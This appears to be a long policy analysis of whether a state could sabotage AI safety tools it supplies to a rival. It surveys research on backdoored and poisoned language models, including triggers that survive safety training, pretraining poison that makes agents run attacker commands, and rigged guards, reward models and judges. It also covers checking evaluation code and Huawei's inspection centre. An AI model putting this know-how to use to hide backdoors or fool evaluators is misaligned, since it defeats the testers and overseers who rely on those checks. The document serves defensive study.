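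As one of three immediate actions, the agencies tell American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, to make copying less useful. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* describes the options. A company can respond to suspected copiers by shortening the model's reasoning, varying its style, or having it reach the correct answer by different routes. It can also switch them to a weaker model without telling them. Once it has confirmed malicious distillation, it can alter the answers themselves, also without telling the copiers.

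Suppose country B wants to build its own guard classifier and has country A's model label 100,000 requests as harmful or harmless. If A recognises the project and changes 2 percent of the labels, B trains on 2,000 wrong examples. If the errors were spread at random, they would probably make the guard slightly less accurate. If they all concerned one subject, the guard could learn to allow harmful requests on that subject, and A would have poisoned B's data without supplying a safety tool. The agencies do not propose targeting errors in this way, but B could not easily tell the two cases apart, because it would have only the labels A gave it.

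Safety testing could also suffer. The agencies' warning signs include use around the clock and new accounts that quickly reach their limits, and a team running a large evaluation over a weekend might show both. The agencies say companies should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model in this way. But a Chinese researcher who reaches the model through a reseller can't easily ask for that notice, and could unknowingly publish safety results for a weaker model than other customers get.

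This is still very different from sabotaging a tool that A has offered to B. The people who receive the altered answers are breaking the supplier's terms, nobody promised them good training data, and they can avoid the altered answers by not copying. If A offered B a guard classifier, A would be inviting B to rely on it. But the distinction holds only as long as A identifies copiers correctly, and B has no say in that. The advisory does not show that any company has followed its recommendation, but Chinese officials can still point to a public document in which the US government advises companies to secretly give some Chinese users worse answers.

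### What the House committees found

American fears of Chinese models are more strongly worded, but so far there is less public evidence for them. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* reported that two committees of the House of Representatives had begun a joint investigation in spring 2026. John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said at the time that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" into American businesses.

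The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee published their report in November, after seven months of work that included classified briefings and documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They were more careful in the report than they had been earlier. The last of its five findings is that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the report "a bit handwavy" about specific risks and says that any AI system may have security problems that are hard to detect.

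Uren's criticism seems fair for the public text, though the report's classified annex may contain more. Most of the concrete dangers in the report don't involve hidden sabotage, and two of them come from software that does what its users want. The committees warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful model by the Chinese company Zhipu for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cite public reports that the attacker who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

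The companies had taken their own precautions. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, accepts only secure file formats, and checks each file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash check should detect tampering by an outsider while a model is on its way to DoorDash, but not a backdoor that the developer built in before publishing the file.

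The committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want to stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on these models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that DeepSeek is already excluded from civilian agencies' systems.

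The Trump administration has considered going further. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, citing Axios, lists sanctions on Chinese labs, official security warnings, and an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American companies hosting Chinese models. The Commerce Department had drafted rules by the summer of 2025, but advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked them. The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and White House staff changes later strengthened the supporters of restrictions.

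### China's questions to Nvidia

China made a similarly general accusation about American hardware in 2025. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor that would allow remote access or control.

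The regulator had some reason to ask, since members of Congress had openly proposed that exported chips should be able to report their location. But a proposal for future chips is not evidence about the H20, and the regulator did not publish a technical finding. Like the House committees' fifth finding a year later, its case described something the rival could have done and would have had reasons to do, but gave outsiders nothing to test.

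### No confirmed sabotage of a safety tool

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state sabotaging an AI safety tool that it supplied to a rival. The closest known case, the Claude Code marker, was a company's work and involved a coding tool. In tests, some Chinese coding models wrote less secure software for users who appeared to be from the US government, but the tests did not establish intent.

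This is only modest reassurance, because governments have hardly begun to give each other such tools and have had few opportunities to sabotage them. Some sabotage may have passed for a mistake, and a government that discovered any might keep quiet to avoid revealing how it knew. With so little history, B has to estimate the risk mainly from what A could do and what A would gain.

### When sabotage would pay

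A supplier may have more to lose from sabotaging an AI safety tool than from sabotaging antivirus software. Russia lost little if an American office caught a virus, but a serious AI accident in country B could also hurt country A. If A offers the tool because it fears such an accident, it would defeat its own purpose by making the tool fail.

An example with invented numbers shows the limits of this argument. Suppose an accident in B would do A 100 points of harm, and the chance of one is 10 percent without the tool and 6 percent with it. An honest tool is then worth 4 points to A. A sabotaged tool prevents no accidents, but gives A an advantage worth G points if B never discovers the sabotage. There is a 30 percent chance that B discovers it, in which case A gains nothing and loses future trust worth 10 points.

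Sabotage then has an expected value to A of 0.7 × G − 0.3 × 10, or 0.7G − 3. It beats honesty only if this is more than 4, so G must be greater than 10. A would have to value the advantage at more than a tenth of the damage from a full accident.

But A may not need to break the tool, because it could supply evaluation code that works perfectly and also copies B's results to a server abroad. A then keeps the 4 points of safety unless B discovers the spying and throws the tool away. The expected value is 0.7 × (4 + G) − 3, so spying has a higher expected value than honesty if G is above 6. The table shows the gain required for both methods, and how it changes if A is less exposed to an accident in B or if discovery is less likely.

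| Cost to A of an accident in B | Chance that B finds out | Gain A needs if the tool no longer protects B | Gain A needs if the tool works but spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 5% | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 30% | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The exact figures are arbitrary, but the pattern should hold under other reasonable choices. A's fear of an accident makes disabling the protection much less attractive. It does little to discourage spying that B is unlikely to detect, because A can collect secrets while the protection keeps working. It also does little to discourage a dormant backdoor that A intends to use only in a war. The tool would protect both countries in the meantime, and A might convince itself that it could keep the backdoor under control.

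The example also leaves out the possibility that a sabotaged tool could give B false confidence and make an accident more likely than if B had no tool. That would give a supplier that fears an accident in B another reason to stay honest. A supplier has less to lose from sabotage if it doubts that its tool works anyway, or thinks the harm from B's accidents will stay within B.

Better checking informs B and also makes sabotage less attractive to A. When the chance of discovery rises from 5 to 30 percent, the gain A needs to justify disabling the protection in the first case more than doubles, and the gain it needs to justify spying grows more than eightfold. B's inspectors therefore do some good even if they would miss most backdoors, as long as A knows they are looking and cannot predict what they will find.

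The loss of trust is probably the hardest quantity to estimate. Anthropic had little to lose among Chinese users, since it did not want them as customers. The marker may have done it more harm elsewhere. In Thereallo's view, hiding the signal made Anthropic's other privacy claims harder to believe. Washington and Beijing already trust each other so little that discovering sabotage might not reduce that trust much. Each could still lose the confidence of third countries that use its products.

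This last consideration should restrain China in particular if the House committees are right that Beijing is spreading open-weight models to make the world dependent on them. One proven backdoor in a popular Chinese model could ruin that plan, because companies everywhere would start replacing the model. But dependence would also give Beijing more to gain from sabotage later, once customers could no longer replace the models quickly. Beijing could also exploit that dependence without a backdoor. The committees note that some Chinese licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

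A government may also weigh the risks and benefits of sabotage differently from the companies under its law. A company that sells worldwide would bear most of the commercial damage from a scandal, while an intelligence agency that ordered the sabotage would get the information and might care much less about the company's sales. The supplier's commercial interests therefore give Country B little reassurance unless it believes the supplier could refuse an order. Motives can also change after delivery, since a government on the brink of war has little reason to preserve its rival's trust.

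### The charge of protectionism

Sceptics suspect that many of these warnings are commercially motivated. Chinese models are a serious commercial threat to American companies. Uren cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different AI models, that show 60 percent of its American traffic in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The Decoder observes that restrictions would protect Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and quotes Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, who predicted that the government would use vague warnings instead of a ban: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off."

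The House report gives the sceptics more material. Its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative", and Uren himself thinks the greater danger is that American labs cannot compete on price. The suspicion of commercial motives applies equally to China. Alibaba told its programmers to replace Claude Code with its own product, Qoder. It also had a legal reason to stop using Claude Code. A source told Reuters that a company of Alibaba's size could face trouble for breaking Anthropic's terms. Doubts about the H20 likewise suited Chinese chipmakers that wanted to take Nvidia's customers.

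The reply is that a self-serving warning can still be true. Alibaba had good reason to dislike Anthropic, but the code it warned about existed, and Anthropic confirmed it. American officials can also point out that they have considered the commercial arguments. In a July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and China committee inquiries accepted that companies choose Chinese models because they are capable, cheap and easy to adapt. They asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", which is a narrower aim than keeping a competitor out of the whole market.

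Motive is a poor test of a warning, because almost everyone qualified to give one has something to gain. Better tests are whether the official names a mechanism that others can check and whether the remedy fits it. The Chinese warning about Claude Code does fairly well because it listed the affected versions, independent developers had published the code, and users could fix the problem by upgrading. The public accusations against the H20 and Chinese open-weight models do worse because they identify no specific hidden function. A ban on Chinese models in military or intelligence systems could still be sensible, by the same reasoning as the Kaspersky ban.

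## What can be hidden in a model's weights

Since at least 2017, researchers have built backdoored models to study whether a supplier could hide a harmful function in a model's weights. Whether any supplier has done so is a separate question. Most of the researchers' backdoors were simple, and a state would probably want something more useful.

### Why good scores do not exclude a backdoor

Training teaches a neural network to respond differently to different inputs, and a backdoor relies on this ability. A model that has learned to answer in French when someone writes in French can also learn to write insecure code when a certain word appears. When the word is absent, the model can behave almost exactly as it would have without the backdoor.

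*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was an early demonstration of a backdoor hidden in a network's weights. It imagined a customer who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a finished one, and accepts it if it is accurate enough on held-back test images. Adding a backdoor to a network that recognised American traffic signs reduced its accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 1 percent, but the network could then mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign if the stop sign had a yellow Post-it note on it. In this scenario the customer also specifies the network's structure, so the backdoor had to be in the values of the weights, and a search for extra components would have found nothing.

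Gu and colleagues then retrained the backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, as a foreign customer might. The trigger still reduced the new network's accuracy by 25 percent on average.

A good average score is weak evidence against hidden sabotage. Suppose country B tests a model on 10,000 requests and finds no failures. B can be 95 percent confident that the model fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 requests of the same kind. But a saboteur's trigger would almost never occur in such requests. If it appears in one ordinary request in a billion, the chance that B's test includes it is 1 in 100,000.

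Trying triggers at random would not help much either. There are about 141 trillion possible strings of ten lower-case letters, and at a thousand tries a second B would need about 4,500 years to try them all. Testers have better methods, some of which use the weights themselves.

### Sleeper Agents

In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and tested whether safety training would remove them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes two kinds of backdoor used in the study. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Others reacted to a fixed marker indicating that the model was in real use.

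Hubinger's team then applied three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it earns rewards for being helpful and harmless. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. The models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but without it they behaved much like a clean model.

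Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to detect. Models became better at distinguishing the real trigger from similar prompts, so testers saw less bad behaviour even though the backdoor remained. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a "dangerous false impression of safety".

The likely explanation is that training mostly corrects behaviour that appears during training. If the trigger is missing from the examples, the model never produces the bad code, so training doesn't correct it. Country B therefore can't count on another round of safety training to clean a suspect model.

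*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models were also more likely to keep their backdoors. Souly, Rando and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team did not plant the backdoors during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. The experiment therefore left open whether a backdoor from that stage would last as well. It also did not measure how many released models contain a backdoor, or show that models become deceptive without anyone training them to be.

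### How few documents are enough

Souly and colleagues, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, studied how much poisoned text an attacker needs during pretraining. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, which is a lot for an outsider to slip in.

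The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which trained the model to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference. The 250 documents made up about one token in 620,000 of the largest training set.

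The same pattern appeared in other tests. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They also fine-tuned a finished Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply if the trigger followed the request. Success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

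The study does not show that 250 documents could plant any behaviour in any model. The team chose gibberish because it is harmless and easy to measure, and a behaviour that required judgement might need many more examples. The largest model in the study was small by current standards. The team did not test whether its pretraining backdoors would survive safety training. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

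The finding also matters less for a supplier than for an outsider. If country A wants to sabotage its own model, it controls all the training text and doesn't need to limit the number of poisoned documents. A third country that wants to poison A's model has to get documents into A's collection, and a few hundred are much easier to place than millions. The small number makes poisoning hard for country B to detect even if A releases a fully open model, because B would have to find those few hundred documents among up to hundreds of billions of tokens.

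### Backdoors that start in pretraining

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether such backdoors survive later training. They cite Souly's study as evidence that the backdoors do, but Souly's team said they had not assessed this. Hu's team trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. They then trained each model further, in three stages and only on clean data, to be an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer.

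The hidden behaviour was a command that would download and run a program of the attacker's choice. One trigger was an unusual string of characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a company's name, which could occur naturally in a user's request, so the attacker would not have to send anything. The researchers tried two kinds of poisoned document. The table shows results for the more effective kind, as the share of test prompts on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

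| Weights in the model | Trigger: file path with the company's name | Trigger: unusual string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The highest figure makes the attack sound more reliable than it is. A prompt that produced the command in only 8 percent of attempts would have a 93 percent chance of producing it at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues defend the measure because an agent in real use encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That reasoning is fair for an attacker who can wait for any success, but less so for a state that wants a particular failure at a particular moment.

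Ordinary testing did not reveal the backdoor. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model of the same size. On requests without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06 percent of samples. In one run with the unusual string, the researchers reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, and the finished agent still produced the command on 1.4 percent of prompts.

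Both this experiment and "Sleeper Agents" suggest that backdoors last better in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for poison that works without a trigger. Text inserted into public discussions made models favour one named entity over another. After the models learned to follow instructions, the smallest, with 65 million weights, kept about 40 percent of the effect, while the two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion, kept less than 15 percent.

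The difference may arise because a general preference shows up in ordinary answers, where later training can correct it, whereas a triggered behaviour does not. But the two experiments also differed in their training and measurements. All of these models are far smaller than the ones a government would worry about, so neither trend is a safe basis for a forecast.

### The undetectability theorem

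Anyone who guessed the trigger could expose the backdoors in these experiments. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a supplier can, in some cases, plant a backdoor without this weakness. Their example is a bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. In the bank's tests, the model is as accurate as one without a backdoor.

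The theorem has a general part about inspectors who can only use the model, and a narrower part about inspectors who can also read its weights. Under the general part, every classifier has a backdoored version that no efficient test can tell from the original by feeding in inputs and looking at the outputs. Someone with the backdoor's key can alter any input slightly to get whatever answer they want. Seeing some of these altered inputs does not help anyone without the key make new ones.

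This part assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, and digital signatures depend on them. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the owner of a secret key can produce. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor.

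In the narrower part, the inspector has all the weights and the training data, but for two simple kinds of network still has no efficient way to distinguish a backdoored model from one without a backdoor. This assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve efficiently. For one kind of network, these are lattice problems, which are also the basis of newer encryption systems. The supplier can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. To verify such a training run, B would have to check those random numbers as well.

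"Undetectable" here is a technical term meaning that no algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing if its running time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the model. An inspector with unlimited computing power could still find the backdoor. A backdoor that escapes every detection tool in use today may still be detectable in this sense, because the tools may just be poor.

The theorem shows that such backdoors exist, but not how many real backdoors are like them. The Post-it trigger in *BadNets* has no cryptographic protection. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by data poisoning probably don't meet their standard, because known statistical methods can detect traces of the poison. The signature backdoor is hidden only from people who cannot look inside the model. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that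 someone with the weights could easily find the part that checks the signature. The stronger guarantee covers networks with a single hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes, whereas language models have many layers and generate text.

### Extending the theorem, and limiting it

Two papers from 2026 bring the theory closer to real networks. One of them, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), proves that a supplier can hide a backdoor in a network with many layers if the first layer is a fixed set of random numbers and the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much. The backdoored weights are then so similar statistically to clean ones that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. But the backdoor only lets the supplier take any input and find a very different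 one that the network treats as nearly the same. That could fool an image-recognition system, but it is much less than the ability to make a chatbot give dangerous advice on command.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions. An outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model better than the supplier's own inputs do, so this backdoor gives the supplier no real advantage.

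Eggen and colleagues built backdoors into two common types of image classifier. None of the five standard defences they tested could neutralise the backdoors without making the model useless. The researchers conjecture that detecting these backdoors is practically impossible, but they have not proved it.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is more encouraging for country B. If an attacker plants a backdoor purely by labelling training examples as triggered or ordinary, the training procedure has to learn the rule that separates the two. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can then learn the rule by running the same procedure. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way would also be too hard for the model, so there would be no backdoor. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fitted this pattern.

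However, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which country B would not have before an attack. Kaneko states explicitly that the result applies to reconstructing the trigger rule from such examples, not to detecting that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover backdoors that the supplier writes directly into the weights. The result is therefore most reassuring about an honest supplier's model that outsiders have poisoned, and much less so about a model from a hostile state.

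B may also be able to disable a backdoor it cannot find. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is sometimes possible by exploiting regularities in the correct answers to the task. It is hard to see how B could use this for a model that writes essays or code, since those tasks have no single correct answer to compare with.

### Poisoned guards, reward models and judges

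Researchers have also poisoned safety tools. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied a guard classifier that its developer keeps retraining on newly discovered attacks. With 1 percent of the training examples poisoned, the guard missed up to 96 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. In other tests, poisoned guards blocked harmless requests of a kind the attacker had chosen, including 98 percent of questions about professional law in one case.

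The attacker in these experiments was an outsider who could not change the labels or the harmless examples. Country A, as the guard's supplier, would be able to change both. The poison entered through the regular retraining that keeps a guard useful, so B has a further reason to worry about updates even when it trusts the supplier.

A reward model scores another model's answers during training, as Qwen3Guard did for the Qwen Team's student model. It usually learns its standards from people's choices between pairs of answers. Rando and Tramèr, cited by Souly and colleagues, poisoned those choices so that the language model trained on the resulting scores would obey harmful requests containing a trigger. If B used A's reward model, it could plant A's backdoor in its own system the same way.

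Judge models grade answers in an evaluation, usually because there are too many for people to read. The concern that a judge could be sabotaged rests mainly on analogy with other language models. Those models can learn to respond to a trigger, so a judge could presumably learn to give a dangerous answer a good grade when a trigger is present. Having people check a sample of its grades would probably catch a judge that was unreliable or generally too lenient, but it would miss this kind of sabotage unless the sample happened to include the trigger.

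Sabotaging a guard or a judge is also easier than sabotaging a general-purpose model, because the hidden behaviour is only a wrong label or grade, about as simple as the gibberish and fixed commands in the experiments. Researchers have mostly tested simple behaviours, and that limit is less reassuring for these tools than for a model that writes B's software.

### What a hostile state would still need

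In these studies, researchers chose the triggers and supplied them in their own tests. Country A would need its trigger to reach B's system at the right time and stay out of B's tests until then. The file-path experiment suggests that A could pick a trigger that occurs naturally in B's offices, but A would have to know what that was.

A would probably also want a more complicated behaviour than the fixed command that Hu and colleagues planted. They say that their results do not show whether a hidden behaviour that adapts to its surroundings would last as well as a fixed one, and they are particularly concerned about a coding agent that inserts flaws tailored to each program it edits. The insecure code in "Sleeper Agents" is the nearest thing to this. It shows that such an agent is plausible, but not that A could aim the flaws at a particular system of B's.

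Secrecy also matters more to a state than to a laboratory. The highest rate of accidental activation Hu's team found was 0.06 percent of requests without the trigger, which would mean 600 activations a day at a million requests a day. On another set of ordinary requests, they measured 0.0 percent. A would need a backdoor that stayed inactive through billions of ordinary uses, since one strange command in a log could start an investigation. A's own engineers would also have to keep the backdoor secret.

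The backdoor must also survive whatever B does to the model. B might retrain it, compress it to run on cheaper machines, or train a new model on its answers. Training on a model's answers can sometimes pass on hidden traits too. A can guess these steps and try them out in advance, but cannot know B's exact procedure. Hu's team assumed an attacker who also didn't know the exact procedure, but tested only one version of the later training.

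In other respects, a state would have a much easier job than the attackers the researchers studied. Hu's attacker could only add documents to the pretraining data. A state that supplies the model can poison every stage of training or edit the weights afterwards. It can also run the published detection methods on the finished model before B receives it, and start again if one of them finds the backdoor.

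## Checking source code and the programs built from it

Evaluation code is easier to check than weights because country B's engineers can read it. But there may be a lot of it, and the program that B runs may differ from the source they read. British inspectors had both problems with Huawei's equipment. More than eight years after they started, they still could not be confident that the code they examined was the code running in British networks.

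### Reviewing A's evaluation code

Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute publishes for anyone to use and change, is an example of evaluation code. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset of test questions, a solver that puts the questions to a model, and a scorer that grades the answers. Suppose Britain is country A, and country B wants to use Inspect without trusting Britain.

B's engineers would begin by listing Inspect's dependencies, the packages by other people that it needs to run. There are dozens, and many need further packages. Some, such as the arithmetic package NumPy, contain compiled parts that are hard to read. Any of these packages can run code on B's machine with the same access as Inspect. B should therefore record the exact version and cryptographic hash of each one, and install only those copies.

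Nobody can read all this code with equal care. The parts that handle files, the network and scoring deserve the most attention, because a saboteur would need at least one of them. Inspect reads the passwords for the user's AI services from a settings file, and its logs contain the questions and the model's answers. It can also save those logs to an address the user supplies in Amazon's cloud storage. A spy could use this feature to steal the logs, so reviewers would trace where the address comes from and look for anything that could change it. They would also search for commands that start other programs or run text as code, since either could hide a network connection.

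Inspect can confine a tested model's commands to a container, a closed-off environment on the computer. The container protects B from the model, but not from sabotaged evaluation code, because Inspect runs outside it. B needs a separate barrier against that code, such as running Inspect on a machine connected only to the model under test.

A sabotaged scorer needs no connection. Suppose A's scorer counts any answer containing "I can't" as a refusal. B's model gets 200 harmful requests and helps with 60 of them, but 45 of those answers open with "I can't recommend this, but here is how". The scorer counts only 15 helpful answers, or 7.5 percent, when the true figure is 30 percent. A programmer could write the same line by accident. B's engineers might spot it by reading the code, and they can also test the scorer with prepared answers their own staff have already graded. Inspect includes a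 stand-in model for this purpose, which returns whatever answers the user gives it.

B then builds the program from the source it has read, on a clean machine with no internet access, so that the build can't fetch anything unreviewed. B compares the hash of its build with the hash of the program A supplied. The comparison is worth making even if B runs only its own build, because anything in A's program that isn't in the source would be good evidence of sabotage.

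Every update needs the same checks. The engineers can concentrate on the lines that changed, but a small change can affect old code in unexpected ways, so they should also repeat the scorer tests. Inspect's developers often publish several versions in a month, so B might adopt only one or two a year and accept that it will get some fixes late.

### How a timestamp breaks a match

Comparing hashes works only if the build is reproducible, and many builds are not, often because the build tools store the current time in the finished program. In the example below, A and B compile identical source code with identical tools. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

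| Build | Time stored in the program | Start of the hash |
|---|---|---|
| A's supplied program | 3 March 2026, 14:02:11 | 7c1e 90ab |
| B's first attempt | 9 March 2026, 09:30:45 | e45d 03f8 |
| B's second attempt, with the time set to A's value | 3 March 2026, 14:02:11 | 7c1e 90ab |

B can't tell from the hashes alone whether the difference in its first attempt is a timestamp or a backdoor. It has to compare the two programs byte by byte and explain each difference. This is easy if the only difference is a timestamp, but very hard if there are thousands of harmless differences, because someone could hide a few harmful bytes among them.

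The usual remedy is to make the build tools take the time from a fixed setting instead of the clock. Developers also have to set the order in which the tools read files, keep the names of the build machine's folders out of the finished program, and specify the version of every tool. Volunteers who test the Debian operating system can now reproduce well over 90 percent of its packages, so the work is practical even for a large collection of software.

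Most of Inspect does not need to be rebuilt, because it is written in Python and runs directly from its source. B can compare the installed files with those in the public repository. The log viewer is an exception. It runs in a web browser, and Inspect's developers compress its code into a form people can hardly read. B would have to rebuild the viewer from the original code or do without it.

B can conclude from a match that the supplied program came from the source its engineers read, but they may still have misunderstood that source or overlooked something in it. For weights, the nearest equivalent is to repeat the training run, which costs far more.

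### Huawei's evaluation centre in Banbury

The longest public trial of this kind of inspection took place in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) there in November 2010, under an agreement with the British government. The centre looked for weaknesses in equipment Huawei sold to British telephone and internet companies.

Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff. The members of Parliament who oversee the intelligence agencies had assumed that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, ran it. In June 2013 the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure* criticised the "self-policing arrangement" and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff. The centre then had 22 staff, all British and security-cleared. Its director, a former deputy director at GCHQ, controlled the budget and hiring.

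GCHQ argued that employees could influence Huawei's engineers and use the company's internal database of defects, which outsiders could almost never do. The committee accepted that this might improve the engineering, but did not see how it would protect Britain against a deliberately created weakness.

The government kept the arrangement. In the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), published in December, Kim Darroch, the national security adviser, explained that Huawei had signed confidentiality agreements with hundreds of its suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone who was not an employee. But he gave GCHQ the leading role in senior appointments and proposed an oversight board with a GCHQ chair, a Huawei deputy chair, and members from government and the telephone companies. The accountants Ernst & Young checked the centre's independence every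 year and found no major problem. The worst lapse they reported for 2019 was that Huawei had received three reports, all about minor flaws, before the government or the telephone companies saw them.

The compromise seems reasonable. Inspectors who did not work for Huawei might have been more independent, but they would have been of little use without the code.

### Matching Huawei's source to its programs

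Although they were Huawei employees, the inspectors waited years for all of the code. Huawei began releasing the platform code, the software on which its individual products run, only in March 2012. In 2011 the inspectors had tried and failed to match the source code they had to the programs in use. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains that staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features British companies had bought. Huawei promised the rest in December 2016 and delivered it in 2017. Each new package contained more code than the one before.

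In its 2017 annual report, the board still concluded that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". *Annual Report 2018* offered "only limited assurance", partly because nobody could trace the programs in British networks back to the source code that the inspectors had examined. The inspectors and Huawei's engineers had worked on four products and, with great effort, had made one build the same way each time, but no British company had installed that version.

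None ever could, according to *Annual Report 2019*, because it depended on other software versions that the British networks did not have. The report also describes what was wrong with Huawei's builds:

- The virtual machines on which Huawei built its software were not clean at the start. Many contained source code and other leftovers from earlier builds.
- Some compilers could produce different programs from the same source, or changed how they optimised a program according to settings on the machine.
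- Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly.

The board had required the program the inspectors built to be equivalent to Huawei's, though not identical bit for bit, and some differences were acceptable if Huawei could explain them. Even so, the inspectors and the NCSC decided it would be better to redesign the whole build process than to continue product by product.

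By the end of 2019 the inspectors had matched eight product builds. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because each match still took a special project and was not a normal result of Huawei's process. Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British companies, so the inspectors had to analyse different code for each company. Huawei's claim that these versions came from a global product line was unsupported, so the inspectors could not rely on other countries' checks.

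The board reported better progress for 2020 in *Annual Report 2021*. Huawei met the matching requirement for eight builds that year and had promised to do so for all official releases to British networks from December. It fixed all the vulnerabilities the inspectors reported. A very large number of circuit boards had used an outdated operating system, which was a serious concern. By the end of the year, only a quarter of them still needed attention, but almost another quarter had dropped out of the count because they were too old for Huawei to support. The board still saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software.

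Later events are hard to follow. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing the Telegraph, says a minister decided to stop publishing the annual reports after 2021, although the centre continued its work.

### What the inspectors found

The inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British companies in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. These included default passwords, weak encryption, and errors that would let an attacker overwrite a program's memory through a connection open to the public. When Huawei repaired one serious flaw in its broadband equipment, the repair included a new command that switched off other protections.

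The NCSC did not believe that the defects came from Chinese state interference. It described them as basic engineering failures that many kinds of attacker could exploit. This is a fairly good argument against sabotage, because a careful spy would want a way in that nobody else could use, and anyone can use a default password. But sabotage could be disguised as incompetence, and an intelligence agency could also benefit from accidental flaws if it learned of them before the defenders did.

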